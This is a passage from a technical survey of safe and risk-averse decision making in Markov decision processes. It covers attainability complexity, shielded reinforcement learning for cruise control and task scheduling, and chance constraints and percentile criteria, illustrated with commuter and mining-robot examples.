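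The second question doesn't specify a q, so an algorithm first has to find the best value by checking whether the player can guarantee more than 1/2, then more than 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The value is a fraction whose denominator is at most the product of the denominators of the chance probabilities, so a polynomial number of checks identifies it. The algorithm then checks whether the player can guarantee at least that value. Each check depends on the results of the earlier ones. Yamauchi and Tei show that this dependence is unavoidable in general, by building games in which attainability depends on the answers to a chain of logical puzzles. If the second question were in coNP like the first, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

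Their smallest illustration has two linked puzzles. At the end, the opponent chooses between two continuations. In one, the player has a strategy that succeeds with probability exactly 6/128. In the other, the player enters a retry game, and a head brings them to a lottery that they win with probability r. The value of r depends on whether a certain logical formula can be satisfied:

- **The formula can be satisfied.** Then r = 5/128. The opponent picks the retry game, where the player can get as close to 5/128 as they like but cannot attain it.
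- **The formula cannot be satisfied.** Then r = 7/128. Three tries already guarantee 7/8 × 7/128 = 49/1,024, which is more than 6/128 = 48/1,024. The opponent does best to pick the first continuation, and the player attains the best value of 6/128.

The number 6/128 is the same in both cases and appears in the graph. Whether the player can attain the best value depends on how 6/128 compares with r, and finding r requires solving the puzzle. In a longer chain, each puzzle can contain the answers to earlier ones.

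Yamauchi and Tei encode even more information in the exact value. They build games whose value, after a simple conversion, is a whole number with the answer to each puzzle as a digit in base three. For example, the answers 1, 0, 1 give 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. Anyone who could compute the exact value could therefore read off the whole chain of answers. This holds even without a sure condition, so exact values are also hard to compute for players who are not strongly risk-averse. But the value alone does not determine whether the player can attain it, since in the retry game the value is 1 with either opponent strategy.

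The hardness comes from long lists of conditions. If both conditions are parity conditions and at least one has a fixed number of priorities, the first two questions are each in both NP and coNP. The case of arbitrary probability targets is still open when the player has unlimited memory and faces an opponent.

### How many tries an optimal strategy must count

Even a finite-memory strategy that attains the best value may need many memory states. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 1/100, and the opponent can offer a safe reward of 0.999 instead of the retry game. The best value is 0.999. To attain it, the player must also guarantee 0.999 in the retry game, so the chance that every try fails must be at most 0.001. This takes 688 tries, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just below 0.001 and 0.99⁶⁸⁷ is just above it. As in the coin game, the player has to count the tries, so the strategy needs 689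 memory states.

With a fair coin, ten tries would be enough. In general, for success probability 1/Q and a safe reward of 1 − 1/R, the number of tries grows in proportion to Q times the logarithm of R. Making success rarer therefore increases the memory needed much more than raising the safe reward does. Raising the reward from 0.999 to 0.999999, for example, only doubles the number of tries. Yamauchi and Tei prove an upper bound of the same form for all games of a given size, where Q is the product of the denominators of all the chance probabilities and R is a common denominator of the rewards. It is still unknown how fast the memory must grow with the number of states.

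## A cruise controller and a task scheduler that learn within safe actions

The probabilities were known in the commuter and mining robot examples, but the controller of a car or a processor often has to learn them from experience. Learning by trial and error usually involves mistakes, and the strongly risk-averse rule forbids unsafe ones even during training.

Because safety depends only on which events are possible, a designer can often compute the safe actions before learning begins. The controller then tries only those actions and learns which have the highest expected value.

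### Following another car

Uppaal Stratego is a software tool that computes safe strategies and then improves them by learning. One example published by UPPAAL, the project behind the tool, is a cruise controller first described in 2015. The controller drives a car called Ego behind another car called Front, and the distance between them must stay above 5. Once a second, Ego accelerates, holds its speed or brakes, and Front then makes its own choice, which the controller doesn't know in advance. If Ego's actions are chosen at random, the distance falls to 5 or less within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs.

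As in the commuter's game, the tool first ignores the probabilities and finds every choice that still lets Ego keep its distance, whatever Front does. To see what such a calculation gives, suppose that each car can change its speed by 2 per second and that neither can reverse. A car moving at speed v then needs a distance of v²/4 to stop. If both cars are moving at 10, the worst case is that Front brakes to a standstill:

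| Ego's choice for the next second | Distance lost in that second | Distance lost afterwards, if Ego brakes | Safe if the distance now exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hold speed | 1 | 25 − 16 = 9 | 15 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 36 − 16 = 20 | 27 |

At a distance of 20, for example, Ego may brake or hold its speed, but may not accelerate.

The tool then restores the probabilities and simulates many runs to learn which safe choices keep the total distance over 100 seconds as low as possible. Without this step, a safe controller can be useless, because Ego could stay parked, or even drive backwards, and never come near Front. Learning reduces the average distance from 138 to 24. The difference in speed between the cars, which ranged from −22 to 30, now stays between −4 and 4.

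These averages show how much learning helps, but not how much the guarantee worsens the average, because UPPAAL gives no figure for a controller that learns without the guarantee. A second example, a version of the commuter's journey with random travel times, allows that comparison. The fastest strategy takes 15.4 minutes on average but arrives within an hour only about 94% of the time. A strategy that is certain to arrive within the hour but otherwise chooses at random takes about 33 minutes on average. Learning within the safe choices reduces this to 22.4 minutes, so the guarantee adds 7 minutes to the fastest average.

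### What a shield needs to know

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, apply the same division to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the highest rewards. Their shield is a precomputed list of safe actions, like the battery-powered robot's. Because it must interfere as little as possible, it excludes an action only if events could then lead to a breach that the program could no longer prevent.

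One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, and closing it could lower the level by 3. With levels counted in whole litres, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4. The program has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the shield's calculation does not involve energy use. In tests, programs found the best policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

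The designer needs only limits on the flows, not their probabilities, and the limits can safely be wider than necessary. If the designer allows for an inflow of 3 litres per second when the true maximum is 2, the shield blocks the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 90 litres, instead of 93, so the program loses a few options. But if the designer assumes a maximum of 2 and the inflow can reach 3, safety is no longer guaranteed, because opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

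A program cannot safely find these limits by itself. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 has about a 0.004% chance of not occurring in 1,000 trials, so the program could become very confident, but never certain, that it had seen everything possible. If the event is a disaster, the program cannot safely wait for it to happen once to learn about it. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for some prior model of what is unsafe to be the main disadvantage of their method, but they also think it is unavoidable.

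*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead study shields with weaker, probabilistic guarantees.

### Restricting actions during learning, or correcting them afterwards

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learning program. The shield can give the program a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the program's choice and replace an unsafe one. Both keep training safe. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can penalise the rejected action or give it the reward its replacement earned. In either case the program may go on choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

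In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The program could rank several actions, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

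Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compare using a shield throughout training with adding it only once training is over. They tested both on a version of the cruise controller, in which a lower cost means that Ego follows Front more closely. When the late shield had to replace an action and several safe ones were available, they tried four ways of choosing between them:

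| When the shield is used | How it replaces unsafe actions | Cost | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training | To minimise replacements | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training | By the program's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training | Not needed | 6,912 | – |

Using the shield during training lowered the cost by 36% compared with the best late correction. The commuter's journey shows why. A program trained without a deadline learns to drive, because the car is fastest on average. If a shield then forbids the car, the program has to take the train or cycle, but it has not been trained to decide how many delays to accept at the station. A program trained with the shield spends all its training on the choices the shield allows.

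Brorholt and colleagues also tried training without a shield, using penalties of up to 1,000 for each breach. Larger penalties made breaches rarer but did not rule them out. This is expected because a program that maximises an average can still incur a penalty of any size if the penalty is unlikely enough.

### From continuous motion to a finite list

Calculating a shield requires a finite list of states, but distance and speed vary continuously. The 2015 cruise controller used whole numbers and checked the distance once a second. In UPPAAL's simulation, these numbers matched the continuous values at every whole second, but the distance can be smaller in between. Suppose Front is slower than Ego by 2 at the start of a second and faster by 2 at the end. A distance of 6 then shrinks to 5.5 halfway through and returns to 6. A distance of 5.5 is still safe, but checking only at whole seconds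 cannot confirm that.

Larsen, le Coent and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Control Synthesis for Continuous Systems in Uppaal Tiga*, describe the original strategy as not guaranteed. They compute one that is guaranteed for the continuous system and find it only slightly more cautious. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, handle systems whose motion follows a known formula. They calculate whole-number upper and lower bounds on the motion, so the existing tool can find a strategy that is safe for every value between them. They test the method on cruise control and stormwater ponds.

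For more complicated systems, rigorous bounds can take too long to compute. Brorholt and colleagues instead divide the possible states into a grid of cells and simulate the system from a few evenly spaced points in each. If any simulation from one cell ends in another, they record that move as possible. They then solve the game in which an opponent chooses among the recorded moves.

Their main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. Ten times a second, the player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if it is at least 4 metres high. Each hit costs 1. The table compares some of their results with those of JuliaReach, a program that computes rigorous bounds:

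| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 2 points per cell | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 × 4 points per cell | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 4 × 4 points per cell | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Rigorous bounds | 41 h 5 min | Proved safe |

Sampling is more than a hundred times faster, but it can miss a possible move, and Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot give hard guarantees. They test each shield on a million runs with a player who chooses at random. If no run fails, they can be 99% confident that the probability of failure per run is below about 5 in a million. This is strong evidence of safety, but since each run of the ball game lasts up to two minutes, it still allows for about one failure per year of continuous play.

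Another problem is that wide cells make the shield too cautious, because a cell counts as safe only if the player can stay safe from every point in it. For cruise control, a grid of about 190,000 cells gives no safe strategy from the starting position. Halving the cell width does give a shield, but it multiplies the number of cells by eight, because the state has three dimensions. Computing this shield takes 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of points.

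The two errors can hide each other. For an electrical voltage converter, Brorholt and colleagues used coarse cells with two points per dimension and obtained a shield that passed every test. With three or four points on the same grid, they found no safe strategy. The extra points revealed moves that the first calculation had missed, and the cells were too coarse for any strategy to be safe once those moves were included. A finer grid solved the problem.

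Changing the coordinates, as in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), can also help. For the ball, one could replace speed with energy, which stays constant between bounces and hits, so the ball would cross fewer cell boundaries.

### Hard and soft deadlines

Scheduling a processor needs no grid, because a processor's time already comes in separate ticks. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) studies a scheduler that decides which task the processor works on at each tick. Every task produces an endless series of jobs, each with a deadline, and the scheduler can interrupt a job and return to it later. It must meet every deadline for jobs from hard tasks, but it may miss deadlines for jobs from soft tasks. Each miss has a cost, and the scheduler should keep the average cost per tick low.

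Geeraerts, Guha and Raskin introduced this model in 2018 and assumed that the scheduler knows all the probabilities. In their example, a hard job and a soft job arrive together every three ticks, and both are due within two ticks. The hard job takes one tick. The soft job takes one tick with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.6, and missing its deadline carries a penalty of 10.

The scheduler must give the hard job one of the two ticks, which leaves one for the soft job. The soft job therefore misses its deadline with probability 0.6, and the average cost is 0.6 × 10 / 3 = 2 per tick. Never running the soft job is also safe, but raises the average cost to 10/3. Giving the soft job as much time as it needs would reduce the cost to zero, but the hard job would then miss its deadline with probability 0.6.

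Busatto-Gaston and colleagues drop the assumption that the probabilities are known. The scheduler is given the deadlines, how long each job might take and how far apart jobs might arrive, which is enough to compute every safe choice. It then has to learn the probabilities by observing jobs.

The scheduler can easily learn how long the jobs of hard tasks take, because they always finish under any safe schedule. Soft tasks are more difficult to learn about because the scheduler may have to abandon their jobs. If a job could take two, three or four ticks and the scheduler stops it after one, it learns nothing about that job's length. Counting only the jobs that finished would make short jobs seem more common than they are.

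The scheduler therefore waits for situations in which it can finish a soft job, however long the job turns out to be, without endangering a hard deadline. Consider a hard job that arrives every four ticks, takes two and is due within two, so the processor must start it at once. A soft job arrives every three ticks, takes one or two, and is also due within two. The pattern repeats every 12 ticks:

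| Soft job arrives at tick | Ticks before its deadline | Ticks the hard task leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | None |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 and 7 | 6 and 7 |
| 9 | 9 and 10 | 10 |

Only the job that arrives at tick 6 is certain to finish, so the scheduler gets one reliable observation every 12 ticks. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show how many it needs. If a job has r possible lengths, then

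r × (ln 2r − ln γ) / (2ε²)

observations, with the part after the first multiplication sign rounded up, are enough to estimate every probability to within ε, with a chance of at most γ that any estimate is further off. (Each true probability must be greater than ε.) For r = 2, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this gives 2,398 observations, or about 29,000 ticks. Halving the permitted error would take about four times as long.

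The scheduler can always get more observations, because the safe part of the model forms a single end component. It can return from anywhere a safe action takes it, so choosing safe actions at random will bring it to a suitable situation with probability 1. Once it has estimated the probabilities, it computes the best safe schedule for them. If the estimates are accurate enough, the cost is close to the lowest possible. An unlucky series of observations can raise the cost, but hard jobs will still finish on time.

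The system in the first example fails the test for safe learning because its soft job might need two ticks and is never guaranteed more than one. But the test is stricter than necessary. The scheduler could still learn the probabilities, because the soft job has only two possible lengths, and if it is unfinished after one tick, it must be the longer kind.

### The scheduling experiments

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and the largest system in the experiments has about 10³⁰ states. An exact solver could handle only the smallest systems, so Busatto-Gaston and colleagues compared two approximate methods. One, like the mining robot's planner, is a tree search that simulates possible futures before each decision. The other is deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action.

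They ran each method in three ways. The first imposed a very high penalty for missing a hard deadline. The second used a shield that allowed every safe choice. The third always ran the hard job with the earliest deadline and turned to soft jobs only when no hard job was waiting. The last rule is safe and needs no advance calculation, but it forbids some safe choices, such as running the soft job first in the example above. The table gives the average cost per tick for four of the systems:

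| Hard and soft tasks | Tree search: penalty | Tree search: shield | Tree search: earliest deadline | Q-learning: penalty | Q-learning: shield | Q-learning: earliest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Hard deadline missed | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 and 5 | 3.44 | 1.93 | 2.14 | Hard deadline missed | 2.39 | 2.48 |
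| 4 and 12 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Hard deadline missed | 2.68 | 2.87 |

With penalties alone, Q-learning missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems that had them. Tree search with penalties missed none during the tests, but its costs were higher than with the shield in all eight. The shield therefore improved performance as well as safety, probably because the search no longer simulated schedules that it would have to reject.

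The exact optimum is known for the first two systems in the table, and the approximate methods were still well above those values of 0.07 and 0.28. Each average also covers only 600 ticks. Tree search took one to four minutes per decision, far too long for a real processor, although Busatto-Gaston and colleagues expect better code would make it much faster.

### When no list of safe actions is enough

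A shield works when a breach, such as a collision or a missed deadline, happens at a definite moment. It does not work for a requirement such as "keep returning to a good state", because no single action violates that requirement. As with long-run averages, a program could safely take each action once, but repeating it forever would violate the requirement.

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, show how to learn under such requirements. The learner is given the possible transitions and a lower bound on the probability of each, but not the exact probabilities. It discovers the rewards as it acts and tries to achieve a high long-run average reward while meeting a parity condition.

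In one of their examples, the learner can repeat a steady action that always meets the condition, or a risky one that reaches a good state with unknown probability x. To meet the condition, the learner must either keep reaching the good state or switch permanently to the steady action. It first tries both actions to estimate their rewards and x. If the risky action looks better, the learner repeats it in longer and longer series. If it fails to reach the good state during a whole series, it takes the steady action from then on.

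The condition then holds on every outcome, even if the estimate of x is badly wrong. The lower bound on x determines how long each series must be. If x is at least 0.1, the learner can make 51 attempts in the first series and seven more in each series than in the one before, which keeps the probability that it ever gives up below 1%.

This strategy needs infinite memory, because the series grow without limit. Křetínský and colleagues prove the following results for models that form a single end component. The "best average" is the highest expected average that any strategy could achieve under the same requirement if it knew the probabilities and rewards:

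| Requirement | Memory | Long-run average the learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
| None | Infinite | The best, with probability 1 |
| Parity condition almost surely | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
| Parity condition surely | Infinite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |

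The learner can use any positive ε and γ, however small. If a model has several end components, the learner may get stuck in one before it has learned the values of the others. The results then compare its average only with the best achievable in that component.

Even in a single component, the requirement can force the learner to stop exploring. In another example, two good regions are separated by a state that the learner may visit only finitely often. The learner has to cross that state to compare the regions, so it must eventually choose one and stay there. More crossings make a wrong choice less likely but never rule it out, because the learner has to choose after a finite number of observations.

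## Allowing a small chance of failure: chance constraints and percentiles

A commuter who must never be late cannot drive, because traffic is heavy with probability 1/10 and the journey then takes 71 minutes. If the commuter may now be late on up to 5% of days, driving every day is still ruled out, since it would make them late on 10% of days. But they can toss a fair coin each morning, drive after heads, and follow the safe train plan after tails. They are then late with probability 1/2 × 0.1 = 5%, and their average journey takes (33 + 37.453)/2 = 35.2 minutes, which is 2.2 minutes less than with the guarantee.

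This plan is admissible but not quite the best. After a third delay, the commuter could keep waiting for the train instead of cycling. They would then be late only after six delays in a row, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and could offset that risk by driving very slightly less often. This would save about a quarter of a second on average.

### Why a coin toss helps

Without tossing a coin, the best plan within the 5% limit is to try the train once and, if there is a delay, go home and drive. This plan averages 0.9 × 37 + 0.1 × 38 = 37.1 minutes and makes the commuter late on 1% of days, leaving four percentage points of the limit unused. The only faster plan without a coin is to drive at once, which makes the commuter late on 10% of days.

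The gap can be much wider. If driving made the commuter late on 5.1% of days, they could never drive first thing without a coin, but could do so on 98% of mornings with a suitably biased one.

Choosing randomly between plans doesn't help when the limit must hold on every outcome, because a random mix is safe only if every plan in it is safe. The mix's expected value lies between those of its plans, so at least one of them has at least as high an expected value on its own. With a limit on the probability of failure instead, a mix can also include a plan that would break the limit by itself.

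### Five ways to limit risk

Researchers have formulated several problems that allow a tolerable risk. In the table, f is the payoff, τ the threshold, α the permitted probability of failure and c a cost. The last row gives the strongly risk-averse rule for comparison.

| Criterion | Problem |
|---|---|
| Threshold probability | Minimise P(f < τ) |
| Percentile criterion | Achieve P(f ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − α |
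| Percentile query | Achieve P(fᵢ ≥ τᵢ) ≥ 1 − αᵢ for several payoffs or thresholds at once |
| Chance constraint | Maximise E[f] subject to P(bad event) ≤ α |
| Bound on an expected cost | Maximise E[f] subject to E[c] ≤ C |
| Strongly risk-averse rule | Maximise E[f] subject to f ≥ τ on every outcome |

In 1993, D. J. White studied the threshold probability for discounted payoffs and estimated the error of an approximate solution, but the estimate could not be computed. Toyonaga and Nakao (2000) aimed to provide a computable one in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The threshold probability criterion depends only on the chance of failure. With a 60-minute deadline, it ranks the bicycle and the safe train plan equally because both have a zero chance of lateness, even though the train plan is seven and a half minutes faster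 on average.

Jerzy Filar, Dmitry Krass and Keith Ross developed the percentile criterion for long-run averages in 1995. Randour and colleagues apply it to the commuter, who now wants to arrive within 40 minutes on at least 95% of days. Cycling always takes too long, and driving is fast enough on only 90% of days. If the commuter tries the train once and drives if it is delayed, they arrive in time on 90% + 10% × 90% = 99% of days.

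Percentile queries combine several such requirements. In another of their examples, a taxi takes 10 minutes with probability 0.99 but costs more than 10 dollars. A bus costs 3 dollars and takes 30 minutes, but with probability 0.3 it does not leave, and the traveller is back home after half an hour. The traveller wants to arrive within 40 minutes at least 80% of the time and to spend at most 10 dollars at least half the time. Neither the taxi alone nor the bus alone meets both requirements. Trying the bus once, then taking the taxi if the bus does not leave, meets both. The traveller gets to work within 40 minutes with probability 0.997 and spends 3 dollars with probability 0.7.

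In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) prove that some queries need randomisation. Suppose one option gives 1 unit of money and saves no time, and the other gives no money and saves 1 unit of time. The player wants to get at least 1/2 a unit of money with probability at least 1/2, and to save at least 1/2 a unit of time with probability at least 1/2. Only a fair coin toss between the options achieves this. The query sets a separate minimum for each probability, so the player can satisfy it even though no single outcome meets both thresholds.

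Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out the general method of chance constraints in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), after working with Gifford Symonds on schedules for making and storing heating oil at Standard Oil of New Jersey. In planning problems, the bad event is usually entering a forbidden state. The commuter's 5% limit on lateness is also a chance constraint.

A bound on an expected cost is weaker, because individual outcomes can still exceed it. If the commuter's average journey has to take at most 60 minutes, they may drive every day, because driving averages 33. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) warns that a strategy can keep its expected cost within budget and still have a heavy tail above it. Similarly, for long-run costs, if half of all plays cost 0 per step forever and the other half cost 2,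 the expected cost per step is 1, but half the plays exceed a limit of 1. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) compares the two kinds of limit and finds that they lead to different strategies in many problems.

However, a probability is an expectation. If the penalty is 1 for being late and 0 for being on time, the expected penalty is the probability of being late. A planner can therefore treat a chance constraint as a bound on an expected penalty, provided each state contains enough information to tell whether a failure has occurred.

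### One extra line in a linear program

The commuter could delete every move that might make them late when the deadline had to be met for certain, but if a small chance of being late is allowed, they have to keep some of those moves and decide how often to use them.

The enlarged game, in which each state records the place and the time elapsed, still works. A linear program now has an unknown y(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is the probability that the commuter reaches s and takes a there. It minimises the sum of y(s, a) times the expected duration of a, under two kinds of constraint:

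- The probability of leaving each state equals the probability of reaching it.
- The total probability of arriving late is at most α.

The second line is the only addition to the ordinary problem of minimising the average. If the commuter considers only driving and the safe train plan, the program reduces to choosing the probability p of driving that minimises 33p + 37.453(1 − p) subject to 0.1p ≤ 0.05, which gives p = 1/2.

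With one extra constraint of this kind, the strategy needs to randomise in at most one state, so the commuter needs to toss a coin at most once per journey.

The best plan is harder to compute if randomizing is not allowed, because the plan must then pick a single action in each situation, which turns the linear program into an integer program. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs and Stochastic Shortest Path under Local Transitions* (2022) gives a polynomial-time method for approximating the best deterministic plan, but only for models with a restricted kind of transition.

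### Whether the allowance makes the problem easier

For journeys with positive whole-number durations, the results that Randour and colleagues collect do not suggest that softening the requirement makes the problem computationally easier. PSPACE, in the table, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of working space, and it contains NP.

| Requirement | Running time | Hardness | What the strategy needs |
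|---|---|---|---|
| Low average | Polynomial | – | No memory |
| Sure limit | Polynomial | – | No memory |
| Sure limit and low average | Pseudo-polynomial | NP-hard | Memory |
| One percentile | Pseudo-polynomial | PSPACE-hard | Memory |
| Several percentiles, several quantities | Exponential | PSPACE-hard | Memory and randomisation |

A single percentile query requires the same enlarged game as combining a guaranteed limit with a low average. Instead of deleting unsafe moves and then minimising the average, the calculation finds the highest probability of reaching "work" in time. No algorithm can answer every percentile query about several quantities that can go both up and down, such as money.

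For long-run averages, allowing a small chance of failure helps. Randour and colleagues list a polynomial-time method for a single percentile, whereas none was known for the sure version when Bruyère and colleagues wrote. For discounted payoffs, answering percentile queries exactly raises the same kind of open problem as the example of the mining robot that cannot see its rewards. Randour and colleagues therefore solve an approximate version, in which the algorithm may answer either yes or no when the thresholds are within a small margin of what is achievable.

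### The mining robot with a risk bound

For a threshold of 5, the mining robot's best safe plan is to try the general mode twice and then use the sensor, for an expected payoff of 37. The type-1 mode has an expected payoff of 45 but fails one time in ten. If the robot is allowed up to a 5% chance of missing the threshold, it can toss a fair coin to choose between these two plans, for an expected payoff of 41. Without a coin, its best plan is to try the general mode once and then the type-1 mode. This fails with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% and has an expected payoff of 39.

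Larger problems with hidden states need a search. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) introduced RAO*, an algorithm that finds the best deterministic plan for a fixed number of steps while keeping the probability of entering a forbidden state below a bound. It explores the possible beliefs step by step and discards branches that are already too risky. For the parts it has not yet explored, it uses a risk estimate that is never higher than the true risk.

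Such an estimate helps discard branches, but it is dangerous if the search has to stop early. In the 2018 paper that relaxed the robot's original guarantee, Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a risk bound of 2/3. An interrupted search can select an action with an estimated risk of 1/4, although every deterministic plan that uses the action has a risk of 3/4.

Their own planner, RAMCP, maximises the expected discounted payoff subject to P(payoff < τ) ≤ α, and it estimates risk from above. Before each action, it does the following:

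1. It simulates many possible futures, as POMCP does, and stores every history whose payoff reaches the threshold in a separate tree.
2. It computes an upper limit U on the risk at each stored history, counting everything outside the tree as a failure.
3. It solves a linear program over the tree for the action probabilities that give the highest expected payoff within the allowance.
4. It picks an action at random with those probabilities, and then updates the threshold and the allowance for the rest of the run.

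For an action a after a history h, the upper limit in step 2 is

U(h, a) = 1 − Σ p(o | h, a) · (1 − U(hao))

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and hao is the history extended by a and o. The limit for h itself is the lowest among its actions. Before the simulations have found any success, U is 1. Once they have found that the type-1 mode works on type-1 ore, the limit for that mode falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

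Let u be the limit at the start of the run, after the first search. The probability of missing the threshold is at most the larger of u and α. If u exceeds α, the planner can report that it has not secured the bound, and it then minimises the risk. With unlimited search time, the risk meets the bound whenever that is possible, and the expected payoff approaches the best achievable.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on versions of Hallway in which the robot comes across tasks that may bring a reward or a penalty. They compared it with a variant restricted to deterministic choices:

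| States | Risk bound | Payoff with randomisation | Payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,584 | 0.41 | 1,166.8 | 645.0 |
| 7,680 | 0.30 | 695.8 | 107.5 |

Randomisation raised the payoff by a factor of 1.8 in the larger model and 6.5 in the smaller. These figures show how much randomisation can matter, but not how much it raises the payoff at a small risk, because the risk bounds are far above the commuter's 5%. The search also had five seconds for the first decision and a tenth of a second for each later one, which was sometimes too short. In a few cases, a tighter risk bound even appeared to raise the payoff.

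### An allowance that renews itself

If the commuter's coin lands tails, the plan is to take the train, which leaves no chance of being late. The commuter could then argue that a 5% allowance entitles them to toss again. If they reason this way after every tail, they will end up driving every day and be late on 10% of days.

The mistake is to reset the allowance to 5% after the toss. The original 5% was an average of 10% after heads and 0% after tails, so the allowance is now 10% or 0%, depending on the toss. RAMCP's last step updates the allowance in this way. The linear program assigns a share of the risk to each possible action and observation, and the planner keeps only the share for what happened.

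As *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* explains, a limit on the tail of a total cost is not time-consistent, which means that a choice that was best at the start need not remain best later on. The paper therefore compares a finite list of complete strategies, using the whole distribution of each one's total cost. (One could instead require the risk to be at most 5% at every decision. But that would rule out driving altogether, because the risk is 10% whenever the commuter gets into the car.)

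Renewed allowances also add up over time. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, each of which fails with probability r if all earlier steps have succeeded. The risk from any point is the risk of the current step plus the risk of later failure:

risk now = r + (1 − r) × risk from the next step on

With r = 5%, the chance of at least one failure is 5% over one step, 9.75% over two, 22.6% over five and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1% over ten. For example, a commuter who is late with probability 5% each day, independently of other days, has a 40% chance of being late at least once in ten working days. That is acceptable if the 5% limit was meant for each day, but not if it was meant for the whole fortnight.

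A designer who wants to limit the total chance of failure to 5% can divide that 5% among the steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so allowing 0.5% at each of ten steps keeps the total at or below 5%. The shares don't have to be equal, and the method in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) chooses them during operation.

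Dividing the total risk is not enough if the controller keeps replanning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, studied controllers that plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again. On a drive of 100 steps with a permitted collision risk of 1%, a controller that looks ten steps ahead might allow each plan a proportional share of 0.1%. But every plan may place its whole 0.1% on the first step, the only one the vehicle carries out, so the risks over 100 steps can add up to 10%.

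Their remedy is a running risk budget that starts at ρ₀ and grows by δ per step. The controller subtracts the risk of each action it takes, including the risk of an emergency stop straight afterwards. If it cannot find a plan within the remaining budget, it stops the vehicle, and a stationary vehicle counts as safe. The probability of a collision within T steps is therefore at most ρ₀ + δT. Huang and colleagues ran the method in simulations and on a self-driving heavy truck.

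With δ above zero, the bound on the failure probability still grows with time. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. It derives a guarantee for the next few steps of a drive from learned predictions, then adds up the failure probabilities of successive blocks of steps. If each block has a 0.1% risk of failure, the bound reaches 100% after 1,000 blocks and is uninformative from then on. A sure guarantee does not weaken with time, because it rules out failure at every step.

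### Letting the allowance shrink to zero

With an allowance α of up to 10%, the commuter can drive with probability 10α, which gives an average of 37.453 − 44.53α minutes. The average is 37.01 minutes for an allowance of 1%, 37.41 for 0.1%, and 37.453 for zero. In this example, equal cuts in the allowance add equal amounts to the average, including the final cut to zero.

When the allowed chance of failure is zero, the chance constraint requires the commuter to be on time with probability 1. For a deadline, as for any safety requirement, this is the same as meeting it on every outcome the model allows. The same is true of a guaranteed minimum on the mining robot's discounted payoff. The robot's original problem, from 2017, is a special case of the problem RAMCP solves, with the allowed chance of failure set to zero.

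Reducing the allowed chance of failure to zero can sharply lower the payoff that the robot can secure. If its sensor misreads the ore one time in a million, the highest payoff it can guarantee falls from 25 to 0. If a one-in-a-million chance of failure is allowed, the robot can trust the sensor and again secure a payoff of 25.

Sometimes a player can meet every positive allowance for failure but not an allowance of zero, as in the game where tossing carries no penalty but must surely end. For infinite plays, a zero allowance can be much weaker than a sure requirement. In the long-run game with a threshold of −3/2, replacing the sure requirement with a zero allowance raises the best average for a player with finite memory from −1 to 1.6.

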